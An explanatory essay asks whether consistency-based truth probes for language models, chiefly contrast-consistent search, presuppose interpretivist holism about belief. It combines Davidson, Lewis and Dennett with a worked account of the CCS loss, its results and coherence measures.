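# Do consistency-based truth probes presuppose holism about belief?

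## What does it mean to say that beliefs come only in webs?

A truth probe is a tool for finding out which statements a language model takes to be true by examining the model's internal workings rather than relying on what it writes. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some truth probes look for consistency. They search for a pattern inside the model that, given a statement and its negation, marks one as true and the other as false, on the assumption that whatever tracks truth should do this.

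Philosophers have argued for decades about whether believers merely tend to be consistent or whether consistency is part of what makes them believers. Interpretivists take the second view. They hold that to have beliefs is to be correctly interpretable as having them, under principles that include rationality, so nothing has one belief without having many that mostly fit together. If that's right, it makes sense to look for beliefs by searching for consistency. But if it's wrong, or just unsettled, this method may assume a thesis that someone might have hoped to test with it.

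### Beliefs, contents and probes

Ana wants bread on a Monday morning but stays at home because she thinks the bakery is closed today. *The bakery is closed today* is a proposition, something true or false that a sentence can express, and philosophers call it the content of Ana's belief. The belief is an attitude she has to that content. Her neighbour might have another attitude to the same content, such as hoping that the bakery is closed, or supposing that it is to work out what would follow. Beliefs also vary in strength, and Ana's credence is her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If her credence in *closed* is 0.9, and her credences obey the probability axioms, then her credence in *not closed* is 0.1. Credences are coherent when they obey these axioms, and plain beliefs are coherent when they agree with logic.

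As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose the text says that every shop on the street shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday. The activations at the end will differ depending on whether the last sentence is "The bakery is closed today" or "The bakery is open today". A probe is a small separate classifier that takes such a list as input and outputs a label or a probability. The simplest design multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1: p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the function that converts the total. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the activations for true statements tend to lie towards one end of this direction and those for false statements towards the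 other, researchers call it a truth direction.

A probe can classify texts accurately without detecting beliefs. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell which proposition a model represents. A model in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, since a model might represent a proposition as a goal or a mere supposition. Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would encode in its weights. A probe that reads activations can therefore detect, at best, what the model is judging at the time.

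### How an interpreter finds beliefs

Interpretivism grew out of a thought experiment in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), where the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the speaker's opinions. Suppose Ana speaks a language nobody has studied, and on Mondays she looks at a bakery's dark window and utters a certain sentence. If the interpreter knew that she believed the bakery was closed, he could guess what the sentence meant, and if he knew what it meant, he could tell what she believed, but he starts out knowing neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this circle and Davidson's way out of it, the principle of charity, by which the interpreter holds belief constant while working out meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald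 Davidson* divides charity into coherence (find the speaker's beliefs consistent with one another) and correspondence (find them mostly true of the speaker's surroundings).

In *Mental Events*, Davidson argued that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern. Similarly, nobody can give a single object a length without assuming a good deal about how lengths behave in general. On his view, even a well-informed interpreter therefore needs charity. To find Ana in error, an interpreter must first credit her with a good deal of consistency, since "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about".

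Davidson's "Rational Animals" (1982, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001) gives the clearest version of the argument. It begins with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak tree. Davidson notes that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. The question would have an answer for a person, who can believe one of these things without believing the other, but it is hard to see what would settle it for the dog.

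1. A belief is the belief it is because of its content, and two contents can differ even when they concern the same object.
2. Such fine differences in content need a background of other beliefs. To think of something as a tree, a creature must believe many general things about trees: that they grow, that they need soil and water, that they burn. There is no fixed list of these, but there must be many.
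3. Contents also stand in logical relations to one another, and a belief can't change its place in that logical network without becoming a different belief.
4. So a creature with even one belief has a pattern of beliefs that, for the most part, logically cohere.

Suppose someone says that Ana believes the bakery is closed, then adds that she expects to buy a loaf there in five minutes, thinks closed shops serve customers as usual, and sees no conflict between *closed* and *open*. After enough additions like these, the claim that she believes the bakery is closed has no content left. Davidson allows for ordinary irrationality, such as a belief that is reasonable given some of Ana's other beliefs but not all of them. He treats such irrationality as a disturbance that can occur only in a mostly rational mind.

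The argument is weakest where it moves from what an interpreter must assume to what belief is. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* identifies this move as Davidson's standing method: he takes the interpreter's position and infers the nature of belief from the conditions for successful interpretation. The move relies on his assumption that an observer can, in favourable circumstances, tell what an agent believes. If that is true, and if no observer could identify beliefs in a thoroughly incoherent creature, then thoroughly incoherent creatures have no beliefs. The second premise is the one more open to challenge. Davidson's observer watches behaviour, but someone who could read the states inside a creature's head, or inside a model, might be able to identify a belief without starting from coherence.

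Davidson also wanted to conclude that only creatures with a language can think. He had already argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that thought and language depend on each other, but he later noted that many readers were not persuaded. He wrote that the considerations in "Rational Animals" fall short of a proof.

David Lewis answered Davidson within a year and gave the interpreter far more to work with. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asks us to imagine that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. The interpreter is only a dramatic device for asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and Lewis answers with six principles drawn from common sense. Under charity, Karl believes and wants roughly what he ought to, given his evidence and training. Under rationalisation, his beliefs and desires supply good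 reasons for his bodily movements. The other four principles tie what he thinks to what he says and what his words mean.

Lewis makes it a precondition of rationalisation that the ascribed beliefs and desires be coherent enough to compare the expected values of a person's options. Suppose bread is worth 10 units to Ana and the walk to the bakery is worth −2. If her credence that the bakery is open is 0.1, going is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and staying at home, at 0, is better. An interpreter who ascribes those numbers has explained why she stays in. For Lewis, something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if the system as a whole "more or less conforms" to the principles, and where nothing conforms perfectly there may be many equally good compromises. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later conceded that he had put the problem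 too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If others of his kind matter, then perhaps a badly muddled Karl could still be a believer, because he has the kind of internal states that play the role of belief in everybody else.

Daniel Dennett's version is the most permissive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses it alongside Lewis's. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett describes a strategy for prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. They start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards when the thing's behaviour falls short. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably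 predicts is a believer, and there is no deeper fact about whether it is one. Davidson disagreed. He wrote that an onlooker may have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would still be wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built it. Whether a language model meets any of these standards is a separate dispute, but all three accounts make rationality a condition on attributing beliefs at all.

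### Kinds of holism

Philosophers use "holism" for several claims, at least one of which is harmless. This is the claim that an interpreter has to weigh all the evidence together to decide what someone believes. If Ana is at home, she may think the bakery is closed or she may think it is raining, so evidence about the rain bears on both hypotheses. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, observes that all theory choice works like this. Astronomers also weigh their claims about comets together, but this doesn't make one comet's nature depend on another's. A researcher using a probe can therefore accept this kind of holism without presupposing anything about belief.

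Content holism is the thesis that what a belief is about depends on the believer's many other beliefs or inferences. Attitude holism is the thesis that no state counts as a belief, whatever it is about, unless it belongs to a largely coherent pattern of attitudes. Davidson argues for the second by way of the first, but either could be true without the other. The contents of a mind's states might depend on many inferences that are pervasively contradictory, which would meet content holism's condition but not attitude holism's. Or suppose that a state in Ana's head is about the bakery being closed simply because closed bakeries reliably cause it. Its content then doesn't depend on her other states, but one could still refuse to call it a belief until it guides what she does, combines with her other thoughts and excludes its own negation.

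Two rival views of content reject holism. On the molecular view, a belief depends on only a few specific others. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example of "chase", which might mean simply *try to catch*. Similarly, *closed* might depend on the belief that closed shops don't serve customers and on little else. Ana and a neighbour who disagrees with her about nearly everything could then both believe that the bakery is closed. On the atomist view, a state can be a belief with a particular content whatever else the system believes, usually because of some causal link between the state and the world.

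Atomists have a well-known difficulty explaining error. If Ana's state also comes on when the bakery is open but its lights are off, they need a reason to say that it means *closed* and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it means *closed or dark* and is always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014, last revised in October 2026) reviews the proposed answers and finds no consensus on any of them, even among the atomists. Anyone who identifies a model's beliefs by what switches an internal state on faces the same difficulty.

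### From some other beliefs to all of them

Davidson's example of the tree makes a good case that a belief needs some others. Holism makes the stronger claim that a belief depends on all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual argument for holism in terms of words. The first premise is that some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning. The second is that if some are, all are. It follows that all of them are part of its meaning. Atomists deny the first premise, and molecularists deny the second.

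In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), a sustained attack on holism, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore distinguish anatomistic properties from holistic ones. A property is anatomistic if nothing can be the only thing that has it. Ludwig's example is being a letter of an alphabet. A property is holistic if nothing can have it unless a great many other things do too. In *Reflections on Holism*, Lepore treats as a separate question whether someone who accepts anatomistic properties must also accept holism.

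Ludwig reports a further distinction from their book, and it matters most here. The weaker claim is that nobody can believe that the bakery is closed without believing something else. The stronger claim is that there are particular other things that everyone who believes it must believe. Suppose that thinking about bakeries at all requires any twelve of twenty ordinary beliefs about them, and Ana has fifteen. She could give up any three and still think about bakeries. Her belief that the bakery is closed therefore requires many other beliefs, but no particular one.

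Defenders of the step have two main replies. One is that connections spread through the whole language: "squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and so on. But being connected in this way doesn't entail dependence. In the example of the twenty beliefs, a distant change can leave every nearer link as it was. The other reply draws on W. V. Quine, who denied any principled line between the beliefs that fix what a word means and those that merely use it. This is a serious worry for molecularists, who need such a line, but it doesn't establish holism, just as the lack of a sharp line between day and night doesn't mean that it is always night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have also grown more hopeful about drawing the line, though it remains in dispute. The same entry identifies a gap in the argument. Even if everything Ana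 believes helps to determine what she means by "bakery", holism follows only if every change in what determines the meaning also changes the meaning. An exam grade, for example, depends on all the answers, but one more wrong answer may not change it.

The view that each belief depends on all the others would be hard to accept in any case. It would mean that Ana's belief about the bakery became a different belief when she learned the name of her neighbour's cat, and that no two people have ever shared a belief. Ludwig argues that this extreme view also contradicts itself. We count two beliefs as distinct only if it's possible to have at least one of them without the other. Believing that something is a giraffe may require believing that something is an animal, but the reverse doesn't hold, so these are two beliefs. On the extreme view, nobody could have any of their beliefs without having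 all the rest, so by this test each person has exactly one belief. A holist could reject the test, but would then need another way of telling beliefs apart, and Ludwig finds none that works without relying on content.

Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held the extreme view. On that view, each belief requires everything else the person believes, but Davidson says there is no fixed list of beliefs that a given belief requires. *Holism without meaning* (1993), a critical review of the *Shopper's Guide*, makes the related objection that Fodor and Lepore conflate two kinds of holism and misread Davidson and Dennett. So refuting extreme content holism does not refute interpretivism. Interpretivists need attitude holism, which makes the looser demand for a mostly coherent pattern, and a consistency-based probe might presuppose this thesis.

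### The charge against consistency-based probes

Suppose a researcher searches a model's activations for a direction that labels a statement and its negation oppositely, one true and the other false. Contrast-consistent search, a method published in 2022, uses a slightly more exact criterion, confident probabilities that sum to one. The direction the researcher finds labels *the bakery is closed* true and *the bakery is not closed* false, and it divides hundreds of other pairs just as neatly. This does not by itself show that the model has coherent beliefs, as interpretivists say any believer must, because the researcher selected the direction for this consistency.

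If an examiner questions Ana many times and throws away every answer sheet on which she contradicts herself, the remaining sheets can't show that she never contradicts herself, because they would be consistent whatever Ana was like. The same problem arises when a model's verdicts are accepted only if they cohere. Let H be the hypothesis that the model's beliefs form a coherent web, and E the observation that the accepted verdicts cohere. E should change anyone's credence in H only so far as P(E | H) differs from P(E | not-H). The rule for accepting verdicts makes both equal to 1, so E should leave that credence unchanged, however many pairs are tested.

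Finding no direction that passes wouldn't help either. The holist can say that the model has no beliefs, since nothing in it forms the pattern that beliefs require. An atomist looking at the same activations might say that the model has many beliefs and that some of them conflict. For example, one state might track the bakery's being closed while another tracks its being open, with nothing to reconcile the two. The method can never detect such a conflict, because it discards any candidate that would show it, so no result could count against the holist. If the charge is right, the method cannot provide evidence that a model's beliefs form a coherent web, because it accepts only coherent verdicts.

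## How does contrast-consistent search find a truth direction?

The charge assumes that the search itself makes a probe's verdicts cohere. How far that is true of contrast-consistent search (CCS) depends on how the method works. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed CCS to answer questions using only a model's activations, without labels showing which answers are right. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate people's writing may repeat people's mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. In both cases, the model's activations might still encode the right answer.

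Contrast-consistent search looks for truth without using labels. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argues that this can work because truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", where a feature is any property of a text that the activations carry information about. If so, a search for something with those properties should find truth or something close to it. But the claim that few other features have them is a guess about what else a model represents, and the argument depends heavily on it.

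### From questions to probabilities

The researcher starts with questions that have two possible answers and writes each question twice, once with each answer. "Is the bakery closed today? Yes" and "Is the bakery closed today? No" make one contrast pair. x⁺ denotes the first text and x⁻ the second.

Many of the original pairs do not have the form of a sentence and its negation. Only three of the ten datasets consist of yes-or-no questions. Two consist of reviews, and their paired texts end in "positive" and "negative". In two more, the task is to choose between a passage's topic and a wrong one picked at random, so the texts end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". In the other three, which concern causes, story endings and everyday physical tasks, the two answers are often whole sentences. Some later work uses pairs that are closer to true negations. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent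 Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, keeps the original loss but pairs statements such as "Cats are mammals" with their logical opposites.

Next the researcher runs each text through the model separately and records the activations at the last token (a word or part of one), usually in the final layer. This produces two lists of numbers for each pair, a⁺ and a⁻, without changing the model.

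These lists differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is right and the other wrong. The search is meant to find the second difference, but it could easily find the first instead. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would carry no information about bakeries. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes this as removing the direction that encodes the difference in wording.

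A made-up example shows why subtracting each group's average works. Suppose that along some direction the "Yes" texts score 6 when right and 4 when wrong, while the "No" texts score −4 when right and −6 when wrong. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. After the subtraction, every right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores −1, whether it ends in "Yes" or "No".

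The probe converts each adjusted list into a probability with the formula from the previous section, p = σ(w·a + b), using the same weights for both texts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a total (w·a + b) of 2.2 into about 0.9 and a total of −2.2 into about 0.1. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities sum to one exactly when the two totals are equal and opposite. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes this geometrically, with CCS looking for a plane that separates the two members of every pair and lies equally far from both. The truth direction is perpendicular to that plane.

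### The two-part loss

The weights start out random. Training then adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the probe's outputs are from what the researcher wants. For each pair, the loss in CCS is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. Burns and colleagues average the sum of the two terms over all the pairs, train the probe ten times from different random weights, and keep the run with the lowest loss, so this stage uses no labels either.

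Here is what the loss comes to for some possible outputs on the bakery pair.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the probabilities sum to 1.7, which is 0.7 too high, so one term of the loss is 0.7² = 0.49. The other term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.8² = 0.64. Lowering the 0.8 would reduce both terms, while lowering the 0.9 would reduce only the first, so the loss falls faster when the smaller number is lowered, whether or not "No" is the right answer.

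The second and fourth rows show why Burns and colleagues need both terms. Without the confidence term, a probe could score a perfect zero by giving 0.5 to every text. Without the consistency term, it could do the same by giving 0 to every text, labelling both answers to every question false.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) points out that an output near 0 lowers the confidence term, but an output near 1 does not. The pairs (0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8) both miss a sum of one by 0.7, yet the first has a loss of 0.50 and the second 1.13. There is no good reason to prefer labelling both answers false to labelling both true. The paper's corrected version uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.50.

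The confidence term does more than block the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on the language model Llama-2-7b with each term alone, using the corrected confidence term. On five datasets where full CCS reached 87% to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100% and the consistency term alone reached 60% to 70%. The consistency term alone still did badly when they blocked the 0.5 solution in other ways, such as fixing the length of the weight vector.

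Their explanation is that consistency is cheap along any direction where the activations barely vary. Every text gets a probability close to 0.5 there, so every pair sums to roughly one, but this reveals nothing about the texts. The confidence term steers the search towards directions where the activations vary a lot. (The solution that labels everything false wasn't open to their probes, which had no constant b. With activations that average zero, the totals must average zero too, so they can't all be strongly negative.)

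### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely match exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For (0.9, 0.1) this gives 0.9. For (0.9, 0.8) it gives ½(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.55, which still narrowly counts as a "Yes".

CCS finds a line but doesn't determine which end is "true", because the loss is the same either way. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each p into 1 − p. The outputs (0.9, 0.1), for example, become (0.1, 0.9), and the loss is still 0.01. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues picked whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, though they note that conjunctions could in principle settle the choice without labels. Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, observes that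 picking by accuracy takes one bit of information from the test labels. It also means that no probe can score below 50%. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for such probes, uses a learned rescaling of the outputs to avoid the ambiguity.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all weak by present standards, and ten datasets, with about nine wordings of the questions in each dataset. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after a calibration step that shifts the threshold until half the answers fall on each side. A supervised probe, trained on the correct answers, averaged 83.7%, which they treated as a ceiling.

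CCS's advantage over prompting varied by model. With T5, CCS was much more accurate, at 71.5% against 58.8%, but with RoBERTa it did slightly worse, at 62.1% against 64.3%. Its accuracy also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. A simpler method, which takes the direction along which the two members of a pair differ most, came within about a point of CCS's accuracy.

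Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers in front of each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results don't establish that the model knew better than it wrote, because correct answers in the same position had much the same effect. The strangeness of the added text, rather than its falsehood, may have caused the drop.

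The transfer results are more informative. When Burns and colleagues trained a probe only on Amazon reviews, where every text ends in "positive" or "negative", it averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. That is slightly better than the 71.2% that probes averaged on the datasets they were trained on. A probe that had only learned which label tends to be right in one dataset couldn't do this. Burns and colleagues did help the probe by recomputing the averages they subtract for each new dataset, but that takes no labels. So the direction seems to track something common to quite different tasks. This could be truth, or something that correlates with truth in all ten datasets, such as what people would generally say.

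Results on Llama-2-7b are just as uneven. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, CCS reached 99% or 100% on three sets of simple statements, but only 59% on questions about cause and effect and 54% on whether one passage implies another.

### Where logic enters

Recording activations, subtracting averages and applying a linear map involve no logic. These steps assume something about how a model stores information, and someone could make the same assumptions to detect what language a text is written in. The logical assumptions are in the pairing of the texts, the consistency term, the confidence term and the averaging that combines the two texts' scores.

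Pairing is the easiest part of the method to overlook. Burns and colleagues say that they strictly need only two mutually exclusive answers. But the probabilities of two such answers are guaranteed to sum to one only if one of the answers has to be right. "Yes" and "No" meet this condition for a clear-cut question. "Positive" and "negative" meet it only if no review is lukewarm, and "choice 1" and "choice 2" only because the researchers made sure that one of the two topics was correct. In the last two cases, the opposition comes from the design of the dataset, so a model could treat the answers as opposites without any general grasp of negation.

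The consistency term directly applies the probability axioms. It's a penalty, so training can leave some pairs violating the axioms if that lowers the loss elsewhere.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the confidence term can also be read as the law of excluded middle, which they take to say that every statement is either true or false. This seems too generous. Suppose Ana has no idea whether the bakery is closed and has a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Her credence that it is either closed or not closed is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so she fully respects excluded middle. Yet the confidence term would give a probe with the same outputs a loss of 0.25. The term penalises the lack of a definite opinion, and a coherent believer needn't have one. If Ana's evidence is evenly balanced, Lewis's principle of charity even favours ascribing the 0.5 to her. So the confidence term, which contributed more to accuracy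 in Schouten and Bloem's experiment, isn't a coherence requirement.

Averaging makes the final answers coherent whatever the probe is like. The averaged probability of "Yes" is ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) and that of "No" is ½(p⁻ + 1 − p⁺), which sum to one for any p⁺ and p⁻. The incoherent pair (0.9, 0.8), for example, becomes 0.55 and 0.45. Even a probe with random weights would produce averaged answers that sum to one, so the charge is correct for the averaged answers.

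Training only encourages the separate probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, to sum to one, and only on the pairs it uses. When Roger tested the probes on new pairs, they often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as untrue. The loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by giving 0.4 to every text. Accuracy stayed high because the probes usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so averaging still produced the correct classification. A probe can therefore fail the consistency test on new pairs, but the failure can be detected only by checking p⁺ and p⁻ before averaging them.

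## How much of a web do the constraints assume?

Suppose training succeeds completely, and a probe gives every statement and its negation opposite verdicts with full confidence. Its verdicts can still violate logic in many ways, because logic relates a statement to many others besides its negation. For just two simple statements, we can count the ways.

### Counting the labellings

Let p be *the bakery is closed* and q be *it is raining*. Together with *p and q* and the negations of all three, that makes six statements, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label them true or false. Negation consistency leaves 2³ = 8, since the label of a statement settles the label of its negation. These are the eight, without the negations:

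| p | q | p and q | Obeys the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | no |
| true | false | false | yes |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | yes |

In the second row, "the bakery is closed" and "it is raining" are labeled true, but "the bakery is closed and it is raining" is labeled false. Each statement still has the opposite label to its negation, so the row passes the negation consistency test. The rule for conjunction, that *p and q* is true exactly when both parts are, removes this row and three others, leaving four.

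The same count works for everything one can say using only p and q. If logically equivalent statements count as one, there are 16 propositions, including *p or q*, *p if and only if q*, one that is always true (*p or not p*) and one that is always false (*p and not p*). There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label them. The 16 propositions form eight pairs of opposites, so negation consistency leaves 2⁸ = 256 labellings, half of which mark *p and not p* as true. Full coherence leaves four. Each corresponds to a possible world, which here means one combination of bakery and weather: closed and wet, closed and dry, open and wet, or open and dry.

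Labelling the 16 propositions involves 16 free yes-or-no choices. Negation consistency reduces these to eight, and full coherence reduces them to two. The gap grows quickly as statements are added. With a third independent statement, 2¹²⁸ labellings (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) respect negation, but only eight of them are coherent.

So negation consistency links each statement only to its own negation. The eight remaining choices are independent of one another. Schouten and Bloem describe CCS as relying only on the expectation that the probabilities in a pair sum to one, and by this count that is a small part of logic.

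It also follows that adding logical rules would not be enough to find out what a system believes. If Ana thinks the bakery is closed and the weather dry, the labelling for *open and wet* is as coherent as the one that records her opinion. More rules can't distinguish the two, because all four remaining labellings already obey every logical rule. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Hänni proposes extending CCS from negation to every rule of inference. One added penalty would apply to a feature that marked *p*, *if p then q* and *not q* all true. Hänni notes that a fully coherent true-or-false assignment always describes some possible situation, but the rules don't determine which one.

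Hänni compares CCS to the coherence theory of truth, on which truth consists in claims fitting together, and suggests that adding a few labelled examples, such as "2+2=4", would be like adding constraints from the correspondence theory. Davidson's principle of charity requires both coherence and correspondence with the speaker's surroundings. The correspondence requirement excludes *open and wet* when Ana is standing in the sun outside a locked shop. CCS has no such requirement. Apart from consistency, its only restriction is that a candidate must be a direction in the model's activations. That may not narrow the search enough, as there is a proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

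### Telling true from false

Negation consistency doesn't even determine which of the probe's two labels means "true". Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for a statement p and its negation. If the probe is exactly consistent, so that p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ for every pair, the consistency term of its loss is zero and the confidence term is the square of the smaller of p⁺ and 1 − p⁺. Swapping all the probe's answers only exchanges these two numbers, so a probe that is right about everything has the same loss as one that is wrong about everything.

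If the outputs are not exactly consistent, the swap can change the loss, but the change does not depend on which answers are right.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which group contains the truths. Suppose the probe puts *the bakery is closed* in group A and *it is raining* in group B. If the groups separate truths from falsehoods, exactly one of the two statements is true, so their conjunction must be false and their disjunction true, whichever group is which. The researcher then runs the conjunction, "The bakery is closed and it is raining", through the model. If the probe puts it in group B, then B is the false group, and the bakery is closed.

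This works only when the two statements start in different groups. In the table, swapping every label in the fourth row (true, false, false) gives the fifth (false, true, true), which breaks the rule for "and". But swapping every label in the first row gives the last, and both rows obey the rule. Pairing a statement with its own negation would guarantee different groups, since *p and not p* is always false, though a contradiction is an odd text to run through a language model.

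The repair needs more logic than the pair supplies because negation treats truth and falsity alike. Conjunction doesn't, since it is false in three cases out of four. But disjunction is its mirror image, true in three cases out of four, so the tie returns if the meaning of "and" is also in doubt. The fifth row is a consistent labelling if its last column stands for *p or q*. More generally, exchanging "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout preserves consistency. Researchers can rule this out because they know what "and" means in English, but Davidson's interpreter starts without a dictionary and would have to work out the meaning of "and" along with everything else.

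Burns and colleagues also require the model to be "able to take conjunctions". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) breaks this down into three tasks: identifying whether each part is true, interpreting the word that joins them, and applying it to get the truth value of the whole. The probe's direction must then pick up the result. In *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) use the logic of conjunction to make CCS fully unsupervised.

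*CCS on compound sentences* also provides some evidence on how well probes handle such sentences. It reports tests on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, using statements built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama 3 70B, CCS probes trained on single answers reached 76% accuracy on single answers and 75% on conjunctions, but only 61% on disjunctions, where random probes reached 55%. Supervised probes scored about 97% on all three, so the information was present in the model's activations.

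A score of 75% may be enough for the repair. The researcher only needs to learn which end of the line is "true", and can take a majority verdict over many conjunctions. That would fail only if the errors leaned heavily in one direction. The low score on disjunctions matters more if the researcher wants to use them too. The post attributes that score to "or" sometimes meaning "one or the other but not both". This ambiguity wouldn't affect the repair, because exactly one of the two statements used in it is true, so both senses of "or" give the same answer.

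### Coherence among many statements

The counts above are for yes-or-no labels, but a probe outputs probabilities. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) measure how far any list of credences is from being coherent. They call a list coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds would produce every credence in it.

A list of credences in *closed*, *raining* and *closed and raining* is a point in a cube. The coherent lists form a tetrahedron with corners at (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which are the four rows of the table that obey the rule for "and". Every coherent list is a weighted average of these four. The tetrahedron fills a sixth of the cube. Negation consistency alone permits the whole cube, since it restricts only the credences in the three negations.

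The measure of incoherence is the distance from a list of credences to the nearest coherent one:

L*(c) = min over t in C of Σ ℓ(tᵢ, cᵢ)

Here c is the list of credences, C is the set of all coherent lists, and ℓ measures how far apart two numbers are, for example by squaring their difference. L* is zero if c is coherent. Otherwise it is positive.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.7 for *closed*, 0.6 for *raining* and 0.1 for *closed and raining*. The first two sum to 1.3, so the conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.3, and 0.1 is too low. By the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent list is about (0.63, 0.53, 0.17), and the incoherence is about 0.013. If the same probe outputs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for the three negations, every pair sums to exactly one, so the CCS consistency term is zero even though the outputs violate the probability axioms.

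The measure has a justification that doesn't depend on any theory of belief. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues about forecasters who are penalized for inaccuracy. If the distance function matches the penalty, replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one lowers the penalty whatever happens. In the example, with squared errors as the penalty, the replacement lowers it by at least 0.013 in all four worlds. Somebody who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer coherent credences.

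The CCS consistency term is the smallest case of this measure. It uses just two events, a statement and its negation, with outputs p⁺ and p⁻, and ℓ is twice the squared difference.

1. The coherent lists are the pairs (t, 1 − t), so the task is to choose t to minimise 2(t − p⁺)² + 2(1 − t − p⁻)².
2. The minimum is at t = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].
3. Each output then differs from its coherent replacement by half of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1.
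4. Substituting this into the expression gives (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which is the CCS consistency term.

The value of t in the second step is also the average that CCS uses as its final answer. So when CCS turns the outputs (0.9, 0.8) into 0.55 and 0.45, it replaces an incoherent pair with the nearest coherent one.

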